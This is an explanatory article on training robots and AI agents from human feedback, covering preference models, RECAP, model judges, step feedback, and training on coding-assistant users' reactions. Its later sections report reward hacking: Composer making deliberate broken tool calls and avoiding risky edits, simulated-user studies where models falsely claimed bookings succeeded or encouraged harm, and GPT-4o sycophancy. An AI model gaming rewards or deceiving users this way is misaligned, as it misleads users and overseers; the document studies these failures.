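A team that assumes the wrong model of how people compare behaviour may still get a good agent. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied what happens when people judge by regret but the software assumes they judge by partial return. The reward model then learns each action's advantage relative to the best policy, which is 0 for the best action and negative for all others. If the learned advantage is exact, using it as the reward leads to the same best policy, and the agent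 learns faster because each step's reward shows whether the action was right.

If the model gives even slightly positive scores to actions that form a loop, the agent can collect reward forever by repeating them and never finish the task. If every loop scores below zero, the agent will try to finish even when it should keep going. In 1,080 simulated runs on small grid worlds, using the learned function as a reward changed performance in 75, and in 73 of those the change was in the direction expected from this bias. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with no further reward, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

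If people judge by regret, a team can skip the reward model. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses contrastive preference learning, which scores a clip by how likely the policy is to take the actions in it. Training raises that likelihood for the clips people chose relative to the ones they rejected, without reinforcement learning.

Comparing complete attempts avoids much of the dispute between regret and partial return. The two predict the same choices if both attempts start from the same situation and run to the end, and chance plays no part. However, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that it is harder for the reward model to identify which part of a long attempt led to the preference.

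A team can also change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught some raters to judge by partial return and others by regret, and both groups' choices came to match the intended model closely. Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller and less reliable effect. In a follow-up experiment with a new task, raters trained on one of the models showed no sign of following it, possibly because applying it was too tiring.

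## Training on attempts that people mark as success or failure

An outcome label shows whether an attempt was good enough, which a comparison between attempts does not. However, the training method must still determine which of the thousands of actions in the attempt to encourage.

Amin and colleagues do this with RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), the method they used to train π*0.6, the laundry robot's policy. RECAP uses the success and failure labels to train a network that estimates how the rest of an attempt will go, then uses changes in that estimate to mark individual actions as good or bad.

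### From one label to a value for every moment

After each attempt, raters judge several aspects of the result, such as how neat the fold is and where the shirt ended up. The team combines these judgements into a single success label, which determines the reward described earlier. Each step receives −1, and a failed attempt also receives a large penalty at the end.

These rewards train a value function, a network that takes the camera images and the instruction and predicts the return from that moment to the end of the attempt. The training target for each moment is the return that followed it, which in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. In a successful fold that took 6,000 steps, for example, the target for the images from step 2,000 is about −4,000.

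Similar-looking moments can lead to quick folds, slow folds or failures. The network therefore divides the possible returns into 201 bins and gives each a probability. The value, V, is the average of the bins weighted by those probabilities. In practice, the software rescales each task's returns to lie between −1 and 0 so that one network can handle both long and short tasks.

RECAP calculates an action's advantage by looking 50 steps ahead, which is one second for this robot:

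A = (reward over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now).

If the robot works at its usual pace, it loses 50 points over the 50 steps and the expected remaining time falls by 50 steps, so the advantage is 0.

### One shirt, worked through

Suppose the robot folds a T-shirt in two minutes and the raters mark it as a success. Three moments from the attempt might look like this, with invented values in steps:

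| What happens | V before | V 50 steps later | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot smooths a sleeve at its usual pace | −4,000 | −3,950 | 0 |
| One pull flattens most of the shirt | −3,800 | −3,400 | 350 |
| An arm swings up and crumples the folded shirt | −1,000 | −2,500 | −1,550 |

A threshold turns these numbers into positive or negative marks. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40% of the robot's own data counts as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, they raised it until only about 10% did, because the policy trained on demonstrations was already reliable but slow. If the threshold here is 100, only the pull that flattened the shirt is positive, and smoothing the sleeve is negative even though nothing went wrong.

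The label on an attempt therefore may not fit every action in it. In one failed attempt that the team describes, the robot successfully opened a fridge door but then tipped over the water filter it was supposed to take out. The value function's estimate fell when the filter tipped over.

The policy then trains on all of this data, good and bad. Its input includes the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and it learns to predict the recorded action given that text. When the robot runs, the text is always "Advantage: positive", and the value function is no longer needed.

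This changes the robot's behaviour. Suppose that in a given situation the robot has grasped the hem 20% of the time and the sleeve 80% of the time, and that the value function marked 60% of the hem grasps as positive but only 10% of the sleeve grasps. Positive hem grasps then make up 12% of the data and positive sleeve grasps 8%, so a policy that has learned these proportions will choose the hem 60% of the time when its input is "positive", three times as often as before.

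The effect can be made stronger. The team leaves the text out of 30% of the training examples, so the policy also learns how the robot usually behaves. It can then act according to

π_new(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) × (π(a | positive, o) / π(a | o))^β,

where ∝ means "in proportion to". With β = 1 this gives the 60% above, and with β = 2 it gives 90%. Amin and colleagues found that high values of β can make the robot's movements too aggressive, so they rely mainly on the threshold and keep β moderate.

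On the T-shirts and shorts task, RECAP did better than two established methods that used the same data. One of them, advantage-weighted regression, copies good actions more strongly and largely ignores bad ones. It succeeded reasonably often, but the robot worked much more slowly than with RECAP. The other, a version of the widely used algorithm PPO, was stable only when each update was small, and it did much worse than RECAP.

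### Why human corrections are always positive

When an operator takes over to fix a mistake, RECAP marks the corrective actions as positive regardless of the value function's estimate, while the robot's own actions keep their calculated marks.

Amin and colleagues could have calculated the marks for corrections too, but chose not to so that the policy would copy the operator, as in DAgger. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would be unlikely to find by itself. Calculated marks might also undervalue a recovery that begins by undoing something, because the benefit may take more than one second to appear. The team lists its rule for corrections among the choices that may not be the best.

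The T-shirts and shorts task included no corrections. People found it hard to step in usefully as the robot approached the speed of an expert operator.

### What the practice achieved

In each round of training, the robot attempts the task, people label the attempts, and the value function and policy are trained on all the data collected for that task so far. Each round starts from the general pretrained models, because continuing from the previous round's version risked gradual drift.

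The team measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts per round with no corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and throughput was 50% higher after the second.

Assembling cardboard boxes took more data. Each of the two rounds had 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with corrections. Throughput, measured in boxes completed per hour, fell after the first round and then doubled in the second, while the success rate rose both times. The first round therefore seems to have made the robot more reliable but slower. The final policy folded and labelled boxes within the ten-minute limit about 90% of the time, and most of its failures came from running out of time.

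The largest gains were in making espresso and in folding a wider range of laundry, where throughput more than doubled compared with a policy trained further on demonstrations alone. The laundry figure was measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest of the 11 item types.

The team also tested whether RECAP could remove one specific mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. The paper describes this as learning without corrections, but an appendix to the preprint lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot learned from practice alone. The test also used only one shirt and a fixed starting position.

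People still had to label each attempt, make corrections and reset the scene afterwards. They were also an important source of new ideas, because the robot explored only by randomly varying what it already did. A very different way of folding would probably have had to come from an operator.

### Marks in the prompt

RECAP produced a separate policy for each task. In April 2026, Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, described a single model from the same company that handles many tasks and robots without further training for each. It uses more detailed human marks, and it receives them directly in its prompt:

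- **Quality** is a score from 1 to 5 that a person gives to the whole attempt.
- **Mistake** is true or false for each segment of the attempt, according to whether a person saw an error there, such as a missed grasp.
- **Speed** is the length of the attempt in steps, rounded to the nearest 500. The software measures this itself.

A prompt for peeling vegetables might contain "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false." This describes an excellent attempt lasting 8,000 steps, or 160 seconds at 50 steps a second. During training, these labels describe the recorded attempt. When the robot works, they specify the result people want, so quality is always 5, mistake is always false, and speed is set to a length that only about 15% of the recorded attempts beat.

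Scores let the model learn from poor attempts without copying them. A slow, untidy fold with a score of 2 still shows how cloth moves and what a half-finished shirt looks like. Without the score, the model would learn to fold that way some of the time. The method in the previous section, which uses separate preference scores, works on the same principle, but π0.7 gets its scores from people's direct ratings.

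The training data therefore includes failed demonstrations and attempts by earlier models, including those π*0.6 made while practising. π0.7 roughly matched the specialised policies on the tasks from the RECAP experiments, with higher throughput on boxes and the wider range of laundry. But it learned partly from those policies' attempts, so the result doesn't show that prompts can replace practice.

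Ai and colleagues found that removing either the marks or the earlier models' attempts made the model do worse on all four RECAP tasks. In both cases, throughput fell most.

Another experiment tested the marks on data of varying quality. The team ranked human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on the whole set, with and without the marks. With the marks, adding data kept improving the results even though the average quality fell. Without them, adding the weaker demonstrations could make the robot worse. A team that keeps only its best recordings may therefore be discarding data that would be useful if someone scored it.

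Task variety also mattered. Removing the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks reduced success on unfamiliar short tasks much more than removing a random fifth did.

### Coaching in words

The prompt can also name the next step, such as "pick up the peeler". This lets a person coach the robot through a new task by choosing each step and leaving the movements to the robot. To cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, for example, the coach tells the robot to open the fryer, pick up the potato, put it inside and close the fryer.

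The instructions then train a second model, which observes the scene and gives the next instruction in place of the coach. On five tasks, including toasting a bagel and scooping rice into a cooker, the robot did roughly as well with this model as with a live coach. Nobody had to teleoperate the robot to teach it these tasks.

Coaching works only if the robot can already carry out each step. Two earlier models performed very poorly with coaching because they did not follow instructions well enough. The tasks may also be less new than they appear. The robot data had no attempts to use an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that related skills may appear elsewhere in the data.

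### Can a model do the marking?

All these methods need people to assess the robot's attempts. For computer-using agents, a script can sometimes check the result instead, as in OSWorld. But someone has to write a script for each task, which is difficult when many results would be acceptable. A good enough automatic judge would remove the need for both human assessment and task-specific scripts.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on long computer tasks. Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Each recording should count as a success for its own instruction and a failure for the other. For example, one instruction was to make a logo with a triangle. The recording for the other instruction showed 115 steps of competent work that produced a logo with a pentagon, so a judge has to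 notice the shape to reject it.

The 425 pairs gave 850 intended successes and 850 failures. Reviewers kept all the failures but discarded 327 (38%) of the successes because of doubts they could not resolve, leaving 1,373 items, typically about 120 steps long. Professionals had made every recording with the instruction in front of them, so the number discarded suggests that people also find such tasks hard to judge. Lù and colleagues did not measure how often independent reviewers agreed. The remaining successes are presumably clearer than average, which should make the judges' work easier.

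The main test used 528 items that three other models had often judged wrongly. Some judges received the whole recording at once, while others used tools to select and open screenshots. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy, easier items |
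|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, whole recording | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.5, whole recording | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 84.4% |

GPT-5.5 with tools was the best judge on the hard items. Qwen 3.6 27B did worse with tools, falling to 70.4%. The newest of these models came out in April 2026, so current models may do better.

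Judges were especially poor at recognising harmful side effects, in which the agent does what the user asked but also something the user did not want. In one recording, the agent sent the message to a company's all-staff channel, which the instruction had not asked for, and Claude Opus 4.7 still accepted the attempt. GPT-5.5 with tools rejected and correctly classified only 24.1% of such failures, and no other judge with tools exceeded 12.1%. Some of the rest were probably rejected under the wrong category. A polished recording can also mislead a judge that does not know what the user asked for. Without the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B judged 98.9% of the recordings successful.

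A verdict from GPT-5.5 with tools cost about $0.40, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### What wrong verdicts do to training

Lù and colleagues point out that false rejections remove good examples from the training data and false acceptances add bad ones, but they did not train an agent to measure the effect. As a rough estimate from their error rates, if an agent succeeds in half of 1,000 attempts, GPT-5.5 with tools would accept 359 of the 500 successes and 50 of the 500 failures. About 12% of the accepted attempts would be failures.

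That share depends heavily on how good the agent already is:

| Agent's true success rate | Failures among attempts accepted by GPT-5.5, with tools | Failures among attempts accepted by Qwen 3.6 27B, whole recording |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 29% |
| 10% | 56% | 79% |

When the agent rarely succeeds, a judge that wrongly accepts even a small share of failures will mark many of them as successes. A judge is therefore least reliable on the tasks where the agent has most to learn. These figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary training, because the hard items are near misses, and attempts where the agent crashed or gave up should be easier to reject.

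The damage also depends on the training method. An agent that copies the accepted attempts would copy the pentagon. In a method like RECAP, a false acceptance replaces the large penalty at the end with a reward of 0. The value function then learns to rate the situations before the mistake as close to success, and it may mark the actions that led there as positive. Repeated training against the same judge may also teach the agent to produce the kind of failure that the judge accepts.

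A strict judge is probably better for a team that has plenty of successful attempts and trains its agent to copy them, because losing a quarter of the good examples does less harm than learning from bad ones. The choice is harder for a team with very few successes, which may still need people to check the attempts the judge accepts.

### Feedback after every step

A model can also judge the individual steps of an attempt, as in *ComputerSD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where OSWorld's scripts determine whether the attempt succeeded.

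They start from GRPO, an established method in which the agent tries each task several times, here eight. An attempt has a positive advantage if its reward is higher than the average of the eight, and every action in it gets the same credit. Training therefore also encourages clicks that achieved nothing in a successful attempt.

ComputerSD adds an analyser, a model with 8 billion parameters that compares the screenshots before and after each action. It scores the action and writes advice on what the agent should have done. In one task, the agent had to make a program save automatically every three minutes. A version trained only on outcomes typed "3" into a greyed-out box, clicked OK and reported success. Useful advice at that point would be to first tick the checkbox that enables the setting.

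The software then recalculates how likely the agent would have been to write its original response if it had received this advice. For each token, the change is

δ = ln π(token | context and advice) − ln π(token | context).

In principle, training should encourage tokens that the advice makes more likely and discourage the others. In practice, advice lowered the probability of more than 80% of the tokens even when the step was correct. Du and colleagues therefore weight each token by

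1 / (1 + exp(−5sδ)),

where s is the analyser's score for the step. If s is 1, a token with δ = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.92 and one with δ = −0.5 gets a weight of only 0.08. Advice that conflicts with the score then has little effect.

They trained two small agents on 222 tasks and kept 139 others, involving the Chrome browser or several applications at once, for testing. The success rates were:

| Agent and tasks | Before training | Outcome rewards only | With step feedback |
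|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, training tasks | 40.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, unseen tasks | 23.0% | 21.6% | 27.5% |
| EvoCUA-8B, training tasks | 47.3% | 52.2% | 55.7% |
| EvoCUA-8B, unseen tasks | 31.6% | 30.2% | 35.4% |

Step feedback helped most clearly on unseen tasks, where training on outcomes alone made both agents slightly worse. Across all tasks, it added 1.9 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 4.1 for EvoCUA-8B. Each figure is an average of three test runs, but Du and colleagues do not report repeating the training, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

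Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.9% across all tasks when trained on outcome rewards alone and 39.8% with the full method. Three other variants did worse than outcome rewards alone. Adding the analyser's scores to the reward, without the advice, gave 37.4%. Using the advice without the weighting gave 36.6%, and replacing the advice with some written before the attempt gave 35.0%.

Analysing every step reduced the number of attempts per hour from about 370 to 210. With this analysis, Qwen3-VL-8B needed 56% as many attempts to match the final result of outcome-only training, or about the same amount of time. EvoCUA-8B needed 22% as many, or roughly 40% of the time.

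Models, rather than people, scored the steps. The analyser learned from 34,188 steps annotated by a larger model, Kimi K3, and this training raised its agreement with Kimi K3 on held-out steps from 29.9% to 85.3%. Du and colleagues did not compare either model's verdicts with people's. An occasional wrong score does limited damage because the scripts still decide which attempts succeed and the step feedback has a small weight. However, Du and colleagues warn that consistent errors by the analyser could still bias the agent.

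## Learning from the people who use the agent

People who use an agent for their own work judge it without being asked, because they have to decide whether to keep what it produced. Most evidence on these signals comes from coding agents, whose users react many times a day.

### Reading users' reactions

The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, collected 125,528 conversations between a coding assistant and senior software engineers at the team's own company. A language model classified each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous work. It classified 76.6% as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. People seldom praise code that works and usually go straight to the next request.

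Some replies are clear, such as "Revert to the previous version", but others need interpreting. A user who pastes in a new error message is probably reporting that the last change failed, and one who sends the same command for the third time presumably did not get what they wanted.

Each reaction can also mean something other than approval or disapproval:

| What the user does | Usual interpretation | What else it can mean |
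|---|---|---|
| Keeps an edit | The edit was good | Checking it was too tedious, or the user settled for a stopgap |
| Undoes an edit | The edit was bad | It was fine but came with another edit that wasn't |
| Moves on to the next request | The work was acceptable | The user has not tested it yet |
| Sends an annoyed follow-up | The agent failed | The request was unclear, or the user has an unusual preference |
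| Takes over the task | The agent could not do it | The rest was quicker to do by hand |
| Gives a thumbs-up | The response helped | The response was flattering |

Suppose an agent changes 400 lines and makes a mistake in code that rarely runs. A user who skims the first screen and keeps the edit sends the same signal as one who has tested every line. Someone may not find the mistake until weeks later, long after the agent has trained on that signal.

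To limit misreadings, the Qwen Team told the model to quote the user's words as evidence and to label doubtful replies neutral. The model also recorded whether each complaint was fair, and judged about 0.8% of the negative ones unfair. These users were experts, so complaints from the general public may be less dependable. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a model examined feedback from ordinary chatbot conversations and judged that only 47.9% of it applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found a fault in the recipe.

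Even a correct label is hard to use. When the Qwen Team trained a model to copy all the assistant's responses, it averaged 41.8% on three tests of repairing real software. Leaving out the responses users disliked lowered the average to 37.2%, apparently because those responses still contained a lot of competent work. A better method scores each response by how much more likely the model has become to give it since this training began, much as direct preference optimisation does. Training pushes the score above a running average for responses users liked and below it for those they disliked, while the model learns to copy the neutral ones. Compared with copying everything, this method raised success from 54.2% to 59.8% on one of the three tests and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an in-house test.

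A model can also learn by imitating users' finished work. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that suggests code as people type. When their software requests a suggestion, it records the text before and after the cursor. Once the user has moved elsewhere, another model takes the text that is now between those two passages and trims it to the length of one suggestion. The trimmed text becomes the training target.

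Over five months at Tencent Cloud, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. A model can raise this share by making no suggestion when its confidence is low, but the share of code written by the model also rose, though only from 35.2% to 38.3%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code a user leaves behind may be a temporary compromise rather than the best solution.

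### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor trains Composer by reinforcement learning on its users' reactions while they work, which Jackson and colleagues call real-time RL. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens of use.
2. Software converts those responses into rewards.
3. The training program works out how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
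4. The new version goes through a set of tests, in case it has become worse in some unexpected way.
5. If there are no significant regressions, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

This takes about five hours. The tests include CursorBench, which the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a set of tasks from the company's own engineering work. The task descriptions are short, with a median of 390 characters, but the median solution changes 181 lines. The company also tests whether a model edits code when the user only asked a question, and how it handles interruptions.

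The speed means that users are reacting to nearly the same model that is in training. Suppose one version writes too many comments and users delete them. Training on those reactions makes comments rarer. If later rounds reuse the same reactions, they make comments rarer still, and the model may stop writing comments that users would have kept. Jackson and colleagues give this risk as one reason to avoid old data. Even recent reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

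In an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, where different users received different versions, edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. The reported results do not include the starting rates, the number of users or the margin of error. If the changes are relative and 10% of users' replies initially expressed dissatisfaction, the new figure would be about 9.7%. This gain is modest, but a company that releases several versions a day could accumulate many such gains.

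### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Suppose Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. A genuine attempt has an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call counts as 0 because Cursor discards the example. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail.

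Training made genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely, so broken calls presumably became more common by default, even though discarding them did not directly encourage them. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the problem. They fixed it by keeping the broken calls as negative examples at −1 each, which is worse than the −0.6 for a genuine attempt.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on what happened to Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty on that part by not making an edit. For example, a risky edit with a 40% chance of a reward of 1 and a 60% chance of −1 has an expected reward of −0.2, while asking the user a clarifying question gets 0. Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

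Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking the worse choice, no matter how often Composer did it. The team saw the problem in monitoring, where the rate at which Composer edited code fell steeply. Penalising every question would have discouraged the useful ones too. The team changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but has not published the new formula.

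This behaviour could even make the main measurement look better. Suppose Composer makes 80 safe edits, of which users keep 70, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 8. Users keep 78% of the edits. If Composer asks questions instead of making the risky edits, the share rises to 87.5%, but users get eight fewer edits that they would have kept. A team that tracks the share of edits that users keep should therefore also track how many edits the agent attempts.

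### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking but makes it harder to get away with. In a simulated test, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so their reactions expose the cheating, and each hack shows developers a problem to fix.

This seems right for failures that users notice and dislike. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes artificial tasks in which Composer had to rebuild a feature deleted from a working project. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. A real user's request has no deleted answer to recover, so this trick would bring no reward.

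Users also notice faults that automatic judges miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in a model's answers and had a second model revise them. The second model fixed 95.6% of the errors when it was given simulated user feedback describing them, and 86.3% without feedback. In the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, a stronger model acting as judge preferred that revision only 54.6% of the time. They argue that such judges have made user feedback look less useful than it is. An earlier study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), had found that training on user feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

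The argument is weaker when users cannot see the failure or when they like it. An early warning came from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small models of the time, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. There were four kinds of task:

- Users in therapy-style conversations wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
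- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree with even their most extreme views.

In another version of the therapy task, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while everyone else got appropriate advice.

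Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first, mixing in general safety training, did little to reduce harm in the therapy task, even when it made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. The second, having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, the model stopped falsely claiming success but then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

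The researchers designed these simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call the third task's setup unrealistic. The experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that had been trained partly with a new reward based on users' ratings. The model became excessively agreeable and sometimes validated people's doubts or encouraged their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update's changes together had probably weakened the main reward, which had limited this behaviour. Before the release, some expert testers felt something was wrong, but OpenAI went ahead because users in the A/B test liked the model. It began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

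Meta saw a similar effect when it trained its chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users give to about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and this version learned to say goodbye too early, with the share of its messages containing "bye" rising from 0.7% to 2.8%. With a third of the weight on hearts, the chatbot received 9.7% more hearts, its helpfulness score fell by 4%, and the repeated goodbyes did not appear.

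Users can also change their opinion of an agent's output after they act on it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, describes about 50 cases in which people sent personal messages that the model had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, which a rating of the draft alone would not have recorded.

Coding probably supports Cursor's argument better than personal advice does, because broken code tends to cause visible trouble. But the booking task resembles cases where a coding agent falsely says it has run the tests. And Cursor discovered the problem with clarifying questions through its own monitoring.

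### When the verdict comes hours later

Composer currently receives users' reactions within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before returning to the user. They think the feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result.

User feedback may not be much clearer on longer tasks. The Qwen Team's model classified 57.8% of whole conversations as partial successes, 32.6% as full successes and most of the rest as failures. Half of those conversations ended within three exchanges, and a longer task has more parts that can go right or wrong. A larger result also takes longer to check, so users may be more inclined to accept it without reading it.

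The delay makes it harder to train on data from the current version. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor releases a new version every five, the version that did the work is out of date by the time the user sees the result. The team then has to train on older data or release less often.

It is also harder to tell which action led to the result. When Cursor trained Composer 2, it applied the final reward to everything the model had written during an attempt. Dong and colleagues note that software projects can last days or weeks, so it is difficult to tell which of the agent's suggestions contributed to the final code.

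For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback on single steps. For example, Composer might make hundreds of tool calls in one attempt, including one to a tool that does not exist. It receives a "Tool not found" error, carries on and finishes the task, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward. The training software goes back to that step, inserts a short hint listing the available tools, and calculates how likely the model would have been to choose each tool if it had seen the hint.

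The hint might reduce the probability that the model calls the missing tool from 60% to 5%. Training then moves the model towards that 5% when there is no hint, but only at that step. For the rest of the attempt, the model still learns from the final reward. The method resembles the step-by-step advice in ComputerSD. Cursor also used it to improve coding style and communication, but has not published a separate measurement of how much it helped. Someone or something must recognise the mistake before writing the hint, so the method cannot replace the user's verdict on faults that only the user would notice.

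### When users' work is the training data

Usage signals are informative partly because they come from private work. Dong and colleagues' system served more than 10,000 people a day, who each triggered an average of 273 requests, and every request contained the code around the cursor. The researchers see great value in learning business logic and expert knowledge that companies have never published, and describe access to this information as a competitive advantage.

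They also say that such data must be rigorously anonymised to protect users' privacy and companies' proprietary logic. Their software filters out passwords and personal information. A company's pricing method is harder to filter out because it may contain no names or passwords, and removing all such material would make the data much less valuable.

Consent is complicated for similar reasons. Someone who undoes an edit to fix a program may not realise that the action will train a model. The code may belong to an employer or contain information about customers, so the user may have no right to agree on their behalf. The Qwen Team and Dong and colleagues both collected data from employees of their own companies, who might find it hard to refuse.

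Jackson and colleagues do not discuss consent in their account of real-time RL. They are exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which would make it important to keep one customer's patterns out of another's model. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* reports that, in the same week of March 2026, Cursor introduced agents that run code and tools inside a customer's own network. A customer would still need to ask whether records of its employees' reactions leave that network, and whether Cursor trains on them.

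## Checking how far the feedback can be trusted

The training methods described so far mostly assume that people's feedback is right. It can mislead in four ways, and collecting more of it does not fix all of them:

| Problem | Example | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | A rater presses the wrong button | Yes, because the slips tend to cancel out |
| Lack of skill | An operator misses a grasp twice before succeeding | Partly, but better operators may help more |
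| Systematic misjudgement | Most raters overlook a file that the agent deleted by mistake | No, because new labels repeat the error |
| Real differences in what people want | One user wants speed and another wants gentle handling | Only if the data records who gave each label |

Suppose each rater independently judges an ordinary attempt correctly 70% of the time. The majority of three raters is then right 78% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. Now suppose the attempt has a fault that most people overlook, so each rater is right only 30% of the time. The majority of three is then right 22% of the time and the majority of eleven only 8%, so extra raters make the wrong verdict look more certain.

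### Skilled and unskilled demonstrators

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, measured how much the demonstrator's skill matters. For each of several simulated tasks, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations. Six operators of varying skill recorded another 300, 50 each. The team trained two kinds of policy on each set, plain behavioural cloning and a version with a memory of earlier observations. The success rates were:

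| Task | Plain, one expert | Plain, six operators | With memory, one expert | With memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Move a can to a bin | 95.3% | 86.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fit a square nut on a rod | 78.7% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17.3% | 11.3% | 71.3% | 65.3% |

The six operators' dataset was 50% larger, but it never gave a better result. Skill may not be the only reason, since six people also vary more in how they do a task than one person does.

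To look at skill more directly, Mandlekar and colleagues split the six operators into three pairs, with 100 demonstrations from each pair. On the nut task, the policy with memory succeeded 66.0% of the time when trained on the best pair's demonstrations and 39.3% when trained on the worst pair's. Training on all 200 demonstrations from the two weaker pairs gave 55.3%, still lower than training on the best pair's 100.

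Adding the worst pair's demonstrations to the best pair's raised the success rate of the policy with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%, but lowered the plain policy's from 58.7% to 46.7%. Whether a team should discard weak demonstrations therefore depends on the policy it is training.

The reinforcement learning methods then available for picking out good actions from recorded data did badly on human recordings. One of them, BCQ, had a 91.3% success rate at lifting a cube when it learned from recordings of partly trained robots, compared with 65.3% for plain cloning. Its success rate was only 14.0% on the six operators' nut demonstrations.

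Results since then have been better. The experiments with π0.7 described earlier suggest that scoring weak demonstrations is a better default than deleting them, at least for large models. Duration is an easy first indicator of quality, because the less skilled operators' demonstrations took longer. To judge anything beyond duration, someone has to score the demonstrations, and the team then needs to know whether different people would give the same scores.

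### Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest check is to have two people label the same attempts and count how often they agree. That number can be misleading when most attempts have the same outcome. Suppose two raters judge 100 attempts by an agent that usually fails:

| | Rater B: success | Rater B: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: success | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Rater A: failure | 5 | 80 | 85 |
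| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 attempts, but much of that could happen by chance. If each rater called 15% of attempts successes at random, they would still agree 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.61. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half the attempts were successes, the same 90% agreement would give a κ of 0.80. If rater B called every attempt a failure without watching, the two raters would still agree on 85 attempts, but κ would be 0.

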